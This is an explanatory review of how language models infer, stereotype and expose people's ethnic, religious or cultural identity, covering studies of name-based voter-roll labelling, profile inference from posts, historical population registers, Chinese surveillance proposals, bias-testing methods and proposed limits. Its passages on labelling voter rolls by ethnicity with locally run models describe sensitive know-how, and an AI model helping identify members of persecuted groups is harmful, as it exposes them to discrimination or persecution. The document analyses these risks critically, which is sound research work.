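The strongest evidence that people lose homes, jobs or pay because of an accent or a name comes from studies of human decisions. Abdullah describes to Smith American telephone audits in which landlords offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about income. *Name of Thrones* cites an experiment in which job applicants with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. It also cites a Swedish study in which immigrants who changed their foreign names to Swedish-sounding or neutral ones earned 26% more than those who kept them.

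Other research suggests that names sometimes matter less than they seem to. *Name of Thrones* mentions a study in which the link between names and life outcomes disappeared once researchers accounted for people's backgrounds. In research on teachers' expectations, a boy named Damarcus scored only 1.1 percentile points lower in maths and reading than his brother Dwayne. Teachers who see a child every day know much more about the child than a name, unlike the models that had to predict a maths score from a name alone.

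The studies of language models, by contrast, relied on simulated decisions. The models in the Dalhousie study did not screen real tenants, and the eighth-graders never had to revise their essays using the biased comments. These experiments show what a model might do if an organisation relied on it. The actual harm would also depend on how many organisations did so, what other evidence they used and whether their staff corrected the model, none of which the experiments measured.

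Representational harm can occur without a later decision. Advice to leave the area if alone with an Indian insults an Indian user who reads it, even if nobody follows it. Researchers can study such reactions directly. In *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) collected native speakers' reactions to ChatGPT's responses to different varieties of English and concluded that language models reinforce dialect discrimination.

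It is less clear whether reading stereotyped output changes what people believe about a group. Nguyen and colleagues warn that biased stories may harm readers psychologically, but their study had no human participants. The studies of names, essay comments and dialect measured only what models wrote or predicted.

The closest evidence comes from the Zarpie experiments, in which generic statements made people more essentialist. AI-written text could have a similar effect on beliefs about real groups, though readers may trust a chatbot less than they trust a person. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read stereotyped or varied stories about a real group, and measuring their beliefs about it before reading, immediately afterwards and a few weeks later.

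## How correct guesses expose people who have not disclosed their identity

Some people keep their religion or ethnicity private because they could lose a job, a home or, under some governments, their freedom if it became known. A correct label can therefore be more dangerous for them than a wrong one.

Suppose a hostile government wants to find the 10,000 members of a minority among a million people. A weak classifier finds half of the members and wrongly labels 5% of everyone else, so its list has 5,000 members and 49,500 outsiders. A better classifier finds 90% of the members and wrongly labels 1% of everyone else, so its list has 9,000 members and 9,900 outsiders. The improvement spares nearly 40,000 outsiders but exposes another 4,000 members. The second list is also easier for the police to act on, because it is about a third as long and nearly half of the people on it are members.

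### Population registers in the Netherlands and Rwanda

Governments have used accurate lists to find and persecute people. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes ten cases in which officials misused population data in connection with major human rights abuses, or tried to collect more when misuse was very likely. Before the German occupation, Dutch officials completed a register of the whole population, which the head of the statistics office had promoted in 1938 as a help to local administration and social research. By early 1941, the head of the registration office had adapted the register to create special registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti, which helped the authorities find people for deportation.

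About 73% of Dutch Jews died in the Holocaust, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. These countries differed in many other ways, so the Dutch register can't explain the whole gap. A comparison within the Netherlands is better evidence of the register's effect. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees had avoided registration.

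In the 1930s, the Belgian colonial administration in Rwanda used a register to fix who was "Hutu" and who was "Tutsi", categories that had been fairly loose until then. The register still recorded ethnicity in 1994, when the organisers of the genocide used it to plan and carry out killings.

For Seltzer and Anderson, the "ultimate safeguard" is to avoid collecting or keeping data that links a person to a vulnerable group. Dutch authorities did this soon after the war by removing religion from the census and the register. But the safeguard makes discrimination harder to detect, and advocates for some vulnerable groups in the United States and Britain have been among the strongest supporters of detailed records. It can also fail, because persecutors sometimes target groups that nobody foresaw, such as city dwellers or people who can read.

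### Filling in the missing column

Leaving ethnicity out of a record protects people only if nobody can infer it from the rest of the record. In the January study of names, Dasanaike presents language models as a way to make that inference. He cites France, which prohibits collecting racial and ethnic data, and Turkey, which does not collect it because the subject is politically sensitive. Dasanaike argues that the method "circumvents these barriers" because it needs no official data.

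Dasanaike tested the method on voter rolls from six countries other than France and Turkey. Five of the rolls came from the public websites of electoral commissions or from online archives. Anyone who can download such a roll can ask a model to add a column for ethnicity.

Researchers could use that column to study whether minorities vote, win office or receive public services in countries that publish no figures. Many of these questions require only group totals, which can be accurate. In India, Gemini 3 Flash's estimates of the Hindu and Muslim shares were within half a percentage point of the census. In Armenia, it estimated that 1.0% of voters were Yezidis, a minority that the Islamic State group persecuted in Iraq. The census figure was 1.2%.

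A correct total doesn't prove that the model labelled the right individuals, and 1% of these samples is only five to ten people. But the model produces the total by labelling voters one at a time, so someone who wants to persecute a group can use the same method and keep the individual labels that a researcher can delete.

The risk is greatest for people with distinctive names. In Costa Rica, Gemini labelled only 0.2% of voters Indigenous, compared with 2.4% in the census, probably because Indigenous voters' names are not distinctive. This is a failure if the aim is to count Indigenous voters, but it protects those who do not want to be identified. Gemini nearly always recognised Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon, so they lack this protection.

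Dasanaike discusses privacy only briefly, noting that running an open model locally reduces the concerns. Doing so keeps the names from reaching an outside company, but it does not protect the people on the list from whoever is running the model. With a local model, no company can refuse the request or notice a pattern of misuse. The model can be small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Dasanaike trained one with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,200 names labelled by Gemini, and it classified about 80% of a Florida test sample correctly, though it did much worse on Lebanese names.

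### What ordinary posts reveal

A person who posts under a false name can still give away clues about themselves. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. In one example, someone complained about getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 answered Melbourne, a city known for this manoeuvre.

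The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three was right about 95% of the time. It cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took a fraction of the time. Anonymisation software did not solve the problem, because it left in regional expressions and other subtle clues.

The researchers in this study decided the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, without self-reports, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human readers. Only 50 of the 1,184 labels concerned place of birth, and none concerned ethnicity or religion. *GraphProfiler* (2026) still uses the same eight attributes in its main test, so researchers have measured some of the most dangerous disclosures least. According to *Position* (2025), only 5.8% of published research on the privacy risks of language models deals with such indirect inference.

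Location and identity are also easy to confuse. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post that mentions the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), and the price of karak, a spiced tea. These details point to Qatar. But most people who live in Qatar are foreign nationals, so a correct guess about where the writer of the post lives is weak evidence of nationality. The reference to Maghrib is also weak evidence of religion, since someone of any faith might use a prayer to tell the time.

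Newer work looks at clues spread over many posts. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, created 50 fictional users with 500 posts and 1,569 images, and hid private facts in them. Only 8.0% of these facts appeared explicitly, while 63.4% required clues from more than one post. The researchers scored each program by how much harm its correct guesses could do:

exposure score = Σ(g × s) ÷ Σ s

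Here g is how precise a correct guess is, from 0 to 1, and s is how sensitive the fact is for that user, from 1 to 5. Suppose a user's posts reveal a home city (s = 2) and a minority religion (s = 5). A program that finds only the city scores 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29, and one that finds only the religion scores 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71, although each found one of the two facts. Sensitivity depends on the person. Peng and colleagues note that correctly inferring that someone is heterosexual usually reveals little, but inferring a minority orientation can be much more serious. Similarly, in a country that persecutes one ethnic group and not another, ethnicity is more sensitive for members of the persecuted group.

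The researchers' own program, which forms guesses and then looks for evidence across posts, scored 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the best alternative. Because they planted the clues, these scores show what a determined investigator could find but not how often real users expose themselves.

Evidence from real people is less consistent. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found that even simple classifiers could often use Reddit comments to predict attributes such as country of origin better than a naive guess, though this depended on the topic. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what GPT-5.2 Thinking produced about people from conversations, and place of origin scored high in only 50% of cases. Models also guessed ethnicity poorly in the real conversations described earlier. A single chat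 may therefore reveal much less about a person than years of public posts can.

### How users judge guesses about themselves

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, May 2026) reported how 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States reacted to inferences from their own chat histories. A research tool extracted facts from each person's messages and inferred things the person had not stated. Participants could trace each inference to the messages behind it. They rated 215 inferences in total. Nearly everyone rated twelve, six they chose themselves and six the tool had flagged as especially sensitive.

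Most participants were more curious than upset, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Of the 215 inferences, 22 inaccurate ones and 15 accurate ones made participants uncomfortable. One participant felt that an inference about legal records related to gender identity was "a little bit of a violation", especially in the current political climate. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising. They often objected to these inferences because they could not see how the system had made them.

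Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the company running the chatbot, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on a user's behalf. The researchers did not ask about governments or the police.

Participants wanted several kinds of control:

- correcting or withdrawing wrong inferences
- keeping accurate ones but restricting who could use them
- letting inferences expire once a task was over
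- approving any sharing with third parties

Letting users correct a chatbot's guesses works less well for identity than for most facts. A Jain whom a chatbot has labelled Hindu can't correct the label without disclosing that he is a Jain, so he would need a way to delete it without replacing it. Neither correction nor deletion would help against a stranger who runs a model on someone's public posts.

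The participants were few, fairly young and used to AI. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT may not draw or store the same ones. People with more to fear from exposure might have reacted differently or declined to take part.

### What governments have proposed, built and used

The clearest public evidence of state interest concerns China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes banned ChatGPT accounts, including one whose user was probably connected to a government entity and wanted help with a proposal for tracking Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-western China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts whose language resembled that of China's public security system, although the company could not establish who employed their users.

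In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, used procurement documents, laboratory websites and other records to study the automated analysis of minority languages. The table separates what these records show from what the researchers could not confirm.

| System | What it would examine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model" | Transport bookings, compared with police records | Proposed. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used it |
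| Social media "probe" | Extremist speech and ethnic, religious and political content on six platforms | Project plans and promotional material. A user said it was for a government client, but OpenAI could not verify any government use |
| Monitoring of "key persons" online | Posts and videos that the system would collect automatically | A concept. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it |
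| Public-opinion platform at Minzu University in Beijing | Text, images and video in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean | Researchers are developing language models. The complete platform is a stated goal |

Ryan and colleagues write that the Chinese government is already testing some analysis of opinion in minority languages, but they acknowledge that their evidence is partial and do not document routine use of the Minzu University platform. Authorities in Xinjiang use facial-recognition cameras, compulsory phone apps and software that flags supposedly suspicious behaviour, but these systems are separate from the platform.

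None of these cases shows a state using a language model to infer an undisclosed ethnicity from someone's name or writing. The proposed Uyghur warning system would have relied on police records. Chinese identity cards list the holder's official ethnic category, so the authorities seldom need to guess it.

The minority-language work removes a different protection. Commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, handle these languages poorly because serving so few speakers earns little money. Automated censorship has therefore missed much of what people write in them, and the state is now paying to close that gap. The laboratory at Minzu University also wants to analyse posts from countries along the Belt and Road, China's network of foreign infrastructure projects. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, where inferring identity could matter more because China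 has no population register to consult.

### People who get the label by mistake

Surveillance of a group also affects people outside it. The proposal OpenAI describes did not define "Uyghur-related", which could include a Han Chinese woman who married a Uyghur or a trader with Uyghur customers. Language is also an unreliable test, because a Kazakh scholar may write in Uyghur and some Uyghurs can't read it, partly because the government has cut back teaching in minority languages.

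Labelling people by name produces similar mistakes. In Uganda, Gemini labelled 24.7% of the voters in Dasanaike's sample as Baganda, the country's largest ethnic group, but the census figure is 16.5%. If the census figure also holds for the sample, at least 33% of the voters with that label belong to other groups, even if Gemini correctly labelled every Baganda voter.

Mislabeling one person in a survey slightly distorts an average, but a person mislabeled on a police list may face the same questioning, travel ban or detention as actual members of the group. To get off the list, they might have to prove their real ethnicity or religion, which they may also have had reasons to keep private.

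## How to test a system for stereotyping and essentialism

A system that classifies people can go wrong when it chooses a label, guesses without evidence, or writes an answer, and when someone acts on the result. No single score covers all of these failures. The table lists six tests in the order the system works.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare labels with self-reports | The labels usually match how people describe themselves | Whether the system treats those people fairly |
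| Compare errors and coverage between groups | The system doesn't fail one group far more than another | Whether smaller groups inside a label do worse |
| Give it text with no evidence of identity | It abstains when it should | Whether it reads real cues correctly |
| Change only the cue in a prompt | That cue doesn't change the answer | Whether another cue would |
| Measure variation within a group | Predicted members differ as much as real ones | Whether each prediction fits the right person |
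| Measure the final decision or estimate | The effect is small in this use | Whether it would be small in another use |

### Labels and self-reports

Dasanaike checked models' labels against voters' self-reports. This shows whether a label matches what a voter chose on a form, but not whether one label is enough to describe a voter with two backgrounds.

A tester needs to know what a classifier's labels are for, because the most accurate version isn't always the best one to use. In the January study, accuracy reached 84.7%, and 86.7% when the model also received information such as party registration. If a researcher used the labels made with that extra information to study how Black Americans vote, some people would be in the "Black" group partly because they were registered Democrats, so the study would exaggerate the link between race and party.

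The tester also has to repeat the comparison for each group, because an average shows little about any one group. Claude Haiku, for example, left three-quarters of Black voters unlabelled.

### Text with nothing to go on

Most accuracy tests include a right answer for every item, so they can miss demographic bias. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study in which Wyss and Overdorf tested classifiers that pick the author of a social media text from a list of candidates. They found no measurable demographic bias while the true author was on the list. When they removed the true author, the classifiers tended to pick another candidate from that author's demographic group.

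A tester can include text with no real evidence of cultural identity and offer "cannot determine" as an answer. Chen and Xiao (2026) did both in *Beyond the Name*, using 620 invented résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. They started from 20 résumés and wrote 31 versions of each, which differed only in a final section about activities and interests. One version had no cultural markers. The others had explicit, community-related or subtle cues to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Every résumé listed English as the only language.

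Nine models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time overall. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the subtlest cues, each model's rate fell somewhere between 8.6% and 69.0%. A test that used only explicit cues would not have shown these differences between models.

The 69.0% result is not clearly the better one. A model with a low rate may be abstaining out of caution or naming the wrong group, so the tester has to count abstentions and wrong labels separately. The version with no markers is easier to interpret because a model that answers "Anglo" has no evidence about this applicant, though it may be relying on the make-up of Sydney's professions. Two of the three models that Tonneau and colleagues tested made the same kind of guess, labelling as White nearly every user without a cue.

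### Why one cue is not enough

Researchers usually test whether identity changes a model's answer by sending it two prompts that differ only in a cue, such as the user's name. If the answers differ consistently, the cue caused the difference, but it may have suggested more than one thing about the user.

First names carry information about class as well as race. Suppose a model recommends these salaries for the same job (the figures are invented):

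| | Name common in working-class families | Name common in middle-class families |
|---|---|---|
| Black user | $60,000 | $66,000 |
| White user | $61,000 | $67,000 |

A tester who compares the first Black name with the second White name finds a gap of $7,000 and may attribute all of it to race, but the gap is $1,000 when class is held constant. Names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. A model may recommend a higher salary for "Dorothy" than for "Madison" because it associates "Dorothy" with an older woman who has more experience.

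In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing names that signalled one of age, gender or race while controlling for the other two, but they did not control for class. They mainly wanted to find out whether different cues lead to the same conclusion, so they compared six cues across seven models and collected about 10.5 million responses. Four of the cues used a name or an explicit statement, in either the user's message or the system prompt (the background instructions a model receives). The other two used an earlier conversation, either real or written by a language model.

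The researchers looked for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, which made 24 comparisons for each type of cue. They found significant differences in one comparison when the cue was a name in the system prompt, nine when it was a real conversation, and 20 when it was an explicit statement in the user's message. A tester who used only one type of cue could therefore have concluded either that the models treated everyone nearly alike or that they treated groups differently in most comparisons, depending on the cue.

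Yet the answers under different cues were strongly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96. This can happen because the answers depend mostly on the question. A model may tell nearly everyone with chest pain to see a doctor and nearly everyone with a paper cut not to, whatever the cue. This keeps the correlation high, but a conclusion about bias depends on the small differences that remain between cues.

Tonneau and colleagues found that the direction of bias could depend on which cue signalled a user's identity. Their January 2026 study used 14.8 million requests for advice about health, pay and the law, and signalled identity through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, and the same happened for gender. A tester who relied on one cue would have contradicted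 the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

The result that most cues gave may be wrong. Dialect gave a different result in six of the nine combinations, and users may write in a dialect more often than they announce their race, which would make dialect the more realistic cue. The cues also changed other features of the text. For instance, prompts in dialect had a lower reading level, and reading level predicted the models' answers in every combination.

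Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting a separate result for each instead of a single average. Before drawing conclusions, the tester should also check how strongly each cue suggests the intended group to the model and what else the cue changes. GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of users as Black when they said so explicitly, and between 8.6% and 35.6% when the cue was a name, depending on the list of names used.

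### One set of answers or several

A system can pass all of these tests and still make a group look uniform. The homogenization rate is one measure of this, though good guesses can also raise it. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another, based on the words people associate with a prompt. A language model reads someone's list of words and guesses which of two groups the person belongs to. If it is right about half the time, the groups are hard to tell apart. Lists that models wrote on behalf of the groups were easier to tell apart than lists from real people.

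Both measures start from groups that a researcher has already chosen. Cultural consensus theory, a method from cultural anthropology that Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in 1986, makes it possible to check whether a group shares one set of answers in the first place. The researcher asks everyone the same questions and calculates how strongly each pair of people agrees. A standard mathematical technique then breaks the table of agreement into separate patterns, from largest to smallest. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, λ, which measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. The share that belongs to the largest pattern is:

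share = λ₁ ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)

Two invented groups have four people each. In the first, the correlation between any two people is 0.8. In the second, the people form two pairs, and the correlation is 0.8 within each pair and 0 between people in different pairs.

| Group | Eigenvalues | Share of the largest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 85% |
| Two camps | 1.8, 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 45% |

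In the first group, one pattern dominates, so it makes sense to calculate a set of consensus answers. The researcher gives each person a "competence" score for how closely their answers follow the pattern, and gives people with higher scores more weight in the average. Competence only means agreement with the group, so someone with a low score may know the culture well but dissent from it. In the second group, two patterns are equally strong, so an average of everyone's answers might not describe anyone.

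Most culture benchmarks have one correct answer per question for each country, which makes sense only if people in that country largely agree on the answers. If they are split into two camps, a model scores well by repeating one camp's answers and loses points for repeating the other's. Benchmark designers can use cultural consensus theory to check whether people share one set of answers before marking any model wrong.

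In August 2026, Pothugunta and Lalor applied the theory to language models in *Carefully Considering Culture*. They used World Values Survey answers on 12 topics from ten countries, five of them ethnically diverse (such as Malaysia and Peru) and five less so (such as Japan and Greece). They prompted ten models to answer as people from each country, using six versions of the prompt. They then calculated consensus answers for the people and for the models, and compared how strong the consensus was in each group. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the diverse countries first.

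| Topic | Consensus answers that matched | Models' share minus people's, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% / 80% | +16.7 / +17.6 |
| Science and technology | 36% / 48% | +20.2 / +15.0 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% / 36% | −3.1 / −30.5 |

On religion, the models mostly reached the same consensus as people but agreed with each other more than people do. An ordinary benchmark would show only that the consensus matched. On science and technology, the models also agreed with each other more than people do, but mostly on different answers from people's. On happiness, people in the less diverse countries shared a pattern of answers that the models did not converge on.

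The size of these gaps is uncertain. The 60 sets of answers for each country came from only ten models, and one model's answers are likely to be similar when the prompt changes slightly, which would make the consensus look stronger. The competence formula also does not distinguish a person who follows the main pattern from one who consistently reverses it, so a firm opponent of the consensus could score as highly competent. Although the theory can reveal that a country has more than one camp, the study did not identify the camps.

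### Scores that change with the question format

Even if a country has one set of typical answers, a model's distance from them may depend on how the questions are presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for a number instead of the words of an answer, without changing what the questions meant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries.

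A shift of that size can change which country a model seems to resemble. Suppose the average answer is 0.35 in one country and 0.46 in another. A model at 0.40 looks slightly closer to the first. If reversing the order of the answer options moves the same model to 0.52, it looks much closer to the second.

A model can also score well for a country even if it has no information about that country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' scores for all countries were close together near the middle of nearly every scale. A country whose people also give middling answers would therefore seem well represented. Testers need to repeat the questions in several formats, report the range of results, and check that the model's answers differ between countries.

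### Testing for essentialism

These tests measure stereotyping and uniformity, and a system can do well on them while explaining people's behaviour by the nature of their group. For example, a chatbot might describe many different kinds of Sikh but attribute each one's choices to being Sikh.

A tester could give a model the adoption test that psychologists use with children. The answer would show what the model writes about inheritance and upbringing, but it would be weak evidence that the model holds a belief about them. Abassy and colleagues compared models' judgments of generic statements with people's, and they warn against treating agreement as evidence of human-like reasoning.

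A more useful test examines how the model explains behaviour in ordinary output. The tester can present the same behaviour with and without a group label, and count how often the model attributes it to group membership, to circumstances or to the person's own reasons.

### Who decides what is harmful

Someone also has to decide which associations count as harmful. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, kept that decision separate from the search for associations. They asked 23 models to write more than 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as a low income or a religion, and left the rest to the model. Three other language models then recorded the character's remaining characteristics. The researchers looked for pairs that occurred together unusually often:

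lift = P(b | a) ÷ P(b)

Here a is the characteristic in the prompt and b is one the model added. The researchers kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2. When characters worked in business, finance or law, 12 of the models made them Jewish unusually often, with a lift of 8.8.

The researchers found 1,580 associations in all and asked 247 people in Britain to rate them, with about eight ratings for each. The raters judged separately whether an association was common in reality and whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype, because both can be true. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. This included Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 99.7% on BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test of bias, so models evidently recognise stereotypes in questions more easily than they avoid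 them in stories.

The 23 models also rated the associations, and their average ratings correlated at 0.62 with people's. They rated associations involving religion, immigration status, education or income as less harmful than people did, and those involving gender as more harmful. The average differences were at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but they were similar across models from different companies. A developer who uses one model to test another is therefore likely to miss some of the religious and immigrant stereotypes that the tested model produces.

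The human ratings have limits too. All the raters lived in one country, and 89.9% were White. About half of the occurrences of harmful associations involved a pairing that the model produced in only one or two languages. A British rater may not recognise a stereotype familiar only to readers of Hindi or Arabic. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore treat their counts as minimums. They chose a uniform panel because raters from groups with opposing views would have disagreed more.

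That choice makes the scores steadier, but the disagreement between raters is also useful information. If Muslim raters find a story insulting and other raters don't, the median depends on how many of each the researchers recruited. In the study of peoples on China's border, members of each community scored answers about their own people. This brings in local knowledge, though one member can't speak for everyone. A tester can recruit raters from inside and outside the community and publish their scores separately.

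### Acceptable answers and uneven processing

A system can handle stereotypical and counter-stereotypical information differently even when its answers look fine. In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) argues that tests of the final output miss this difference. He and Messi Lee studied it in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The Diversity Science Lab lists their study as accepted by *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

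Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People tend to be slower when the rules pair groups with unexpected qualities. The researchers told a model, for example, to sort men under "career" and women under "family", then asked where "Steve" belonged. In the other condition, they reversed the rule. They counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's reasoning instead of timing it.

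OpenAI's o3-mini used 53.33% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association, and the difference was significant in nine of ten tests. Three other models showed a similar pattern in most tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for race and gender, perhaps because of its safety training. It often wrote about bias in its reasoning, and it refused 21.33% of all requests.

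Output tests can also miss differences in which tasks models refuse if testers count only the total number of refusals. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype, while about 84% of Claude's came when the rule matched it.

Extra tokens don't prove prejudice, because the models also used more of them to pair flowers with unpleasant words. The measure may simply reflect which words usually occur together. None of the ten tests involved nationality or religion. The human test is also in dispute. *New study challenges the core assumption* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in an analysis of 109,000 sessions, people's scores depended more on their efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations.

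Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning reduces such bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings, but Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found no significant reduction across ten models. They also found that stronger implicit associations predicted discriminatory choices in simulated medical decisions. This is a reason to treat tests of implicit association as a warning, and then to measure the decisions directly.

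### The final decision

The way a tester asks for a decision can create or hide a bias. Chen and Xiao had models compare pairs of résumés. When the models had to pick a winner, applicants from other backgrounds seemed to succeed at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. But the models mostly preferred whichever résumé came first, and they favoured résumés with an extra section over those without one. When allowed to declare a tie, seven of the nine models did so at least 94% of the time.

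Khan and colleagues found something similar when they revisited an earlier study of how models value lives in different countries. Its main findings did not hold up once the models could say they had no preference.

An employer with one vacancy has to choose even when two candidates seem equally good, so it's worth testing which résumé a model picks when it can't declare a tie. The tester should present each pair in both orders and compare résumés of the same length.

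Chen and Xiao also asked the models to score each applicant out of 100. The common effect of a minority background was less than 0.13 points. This suggests little bias in how the models scored those résumés, but all the applicants were well qualified and most models shortlisted every one, so the test would not have revealed any bias against borderline applicants.

If the system produces an estimate, such as the gap in home ownership between two groups, instead of a decision, the tester can compare the estimate with the same figure for people who have stated their identity.

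### An invented test report

Suppose a city library wants a chatbot that infers readers' cultural background from their messages and recommends books. The library sets its pass marks before testing.

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels match the self-reports of 1,000 readers | At least 85% | 88% | Pass |
| Accuracy for the group with the most errors | At least 75% | 78% | Pass |
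| Coverage for the group with the most missing labels | At least 80% | 84% | Pass |
| "Unknown" for messages such as "What time do you close?" | At least 95% | 58% | Fail |
| Reading level of recommended chemistry books when only the cue changes | At most half a school year apart for any cue | Name 0.1, stated background 0.2, dialect 1.8 | Fail |
| Variety of recommendations within each group, compared with real readers' choices | At least 80% as varied | 86% | Pass |
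| Reading level of the books that readers borrow | At most half a school year apart | 0.3 | Pass |

The chatbot labelled 42% of the messages that contained no evidence of the writer's cultural identity, nearly always as White British. About 80% of the library's readers describe themselves that way, so most of these guesses would be right and would raise the chatbot's score on an accuracy test.

The system recommended books for children almost two years younger to readers who asked for a chemistry book in a local dialect than to readers who asked in standard English. A test that used only names would have missed this. The books that the two groups borrowed differed much less, because many dialect speakers ignored the recommendations and found a harder book on the shelf.

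## Limits proposed for the use of these systems

The library whose chatbot failed two tests could fix the faults and test it again. It could also limit what the chatbot does with readers' identities, however accurate the chatbot becomes. The table lists six such limits, from strictest to most permissive, as they would apply to the library.

| Limit | What the library would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
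| No classification of individuals | Recommend books from the request alone | It can't check whether it serves some groups worse |
| Group research only | Estimate yearly totals, then delete the individual guesses | No reader gets a more suitable book |
| Self-identification | Ask readers about their background and let them skip the question | Those who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Probabilities and abstention | Record "60% likely" or "unknown" instead of a firm label | Groups with ambiguous names may disappear from the figures |
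| No high-stakes decisions | Allow book recommendations but not decisions about fines or membership | Insulting or unsuitable recommendations remain possible |
| Visible guesses | Let readers see, correct, delete or switch off guesses | Readers have to do the checking |

### Refusing to label individuals

The strictest limit is Seltzer and Anderson's safeguard of not recording who belongs to a vulnerable group. Nobody can steal or demand a label that the library never recorded, but the library would also have to protect its readers' names, because anyone who obtained them could run a classifier on them to guess the missing labels.

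Researchers who build datasets about culture more often let people use the data to draw conclusions about groups but not to judge individuals. Caplan and colleagues set this limit on their Reddit data, which they also restrict to non-commercial academic research. They left usernames out of the public release because people who post in public may not expect researchers to study them.

Research on groups still involves labelling individuals, whether with a group-ness score or with BISG. This limit therefore restricts who sees the individual labels and how long they are kept. Even group-level figures can expose people when a group is small. If a village has one Jain family, the average household income of its Jains is that family's income.

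The restrictions on the Reddit data are in the paper's ethics statement and work mainly as a caution, because the researchers can't monitor how people use a downloaded file. The ACL Ethics Committee, which advises researchers in language technology, likewise suggests questions for authors to consider, such as whether a dataset represents different populations and whether it contains sensitive information. Good answers make a dataset safer to publish but give its authors no control over later uses.

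### Asking people, and recording uncertainty

The United States government's 1997 standards for statistics on race and ethnicity made self-identification the preferred method. Self-identification prevents the harm of having someone else decide a person's identity. The Londoner from the Gujarati family could describe himself as British, Gujarati and Jain, or say nothing.

Asking individuals doesn't settle which categories and questions to use. Bagheri Nezhad calls for communities to help design and check tests of what models know about their cultures. In projects that did this, community members changed which stereotypes and harms the tests covered. Such work takes time and is still rare. Chakraborty and colleagues surveyed more than 375 papers and found 13 that proposed a system with a person in the loop, mainly to supply cultural expertise.

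Self-identification is not always the right way to measure discrimination. A landlord who rejects applicants with Arabic names acts on what he believes about them. He could reject a Maronite Christian from Lebanon who doesn't consider herself Arab, and a study that used only her own description might miss the reason. Researchers may need both her self-report and the identity that others are likely to infer from her name.

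When researchers can't ask people how they identify, they can report probabilities, as in McCartan and colleagues' method, or let the model abstain. Both options at least avoid presenting a weak guess as a fact. Abstention can still hide a group unless researchers report coverage (the share of people classified) for each group, as Pipal and colleagues advise.

### Keeping guesses out of high-stakes decisions

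Authorship attribution, or working out who wrote a text, relies on some of the same stylistic cues as native language identification. Because investigators may use it to look for suspects, researchers have written unusually detailed guidelines for it. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) presents its guidelines as questions for everyone involved, from designers to users. They include whether the project needs a formal assessment of its privacy risks, whether writing style is correlated with the writers' demographic background, whether people can correct a wrong attribution, and whether anyone verifies a result before taking legal action.

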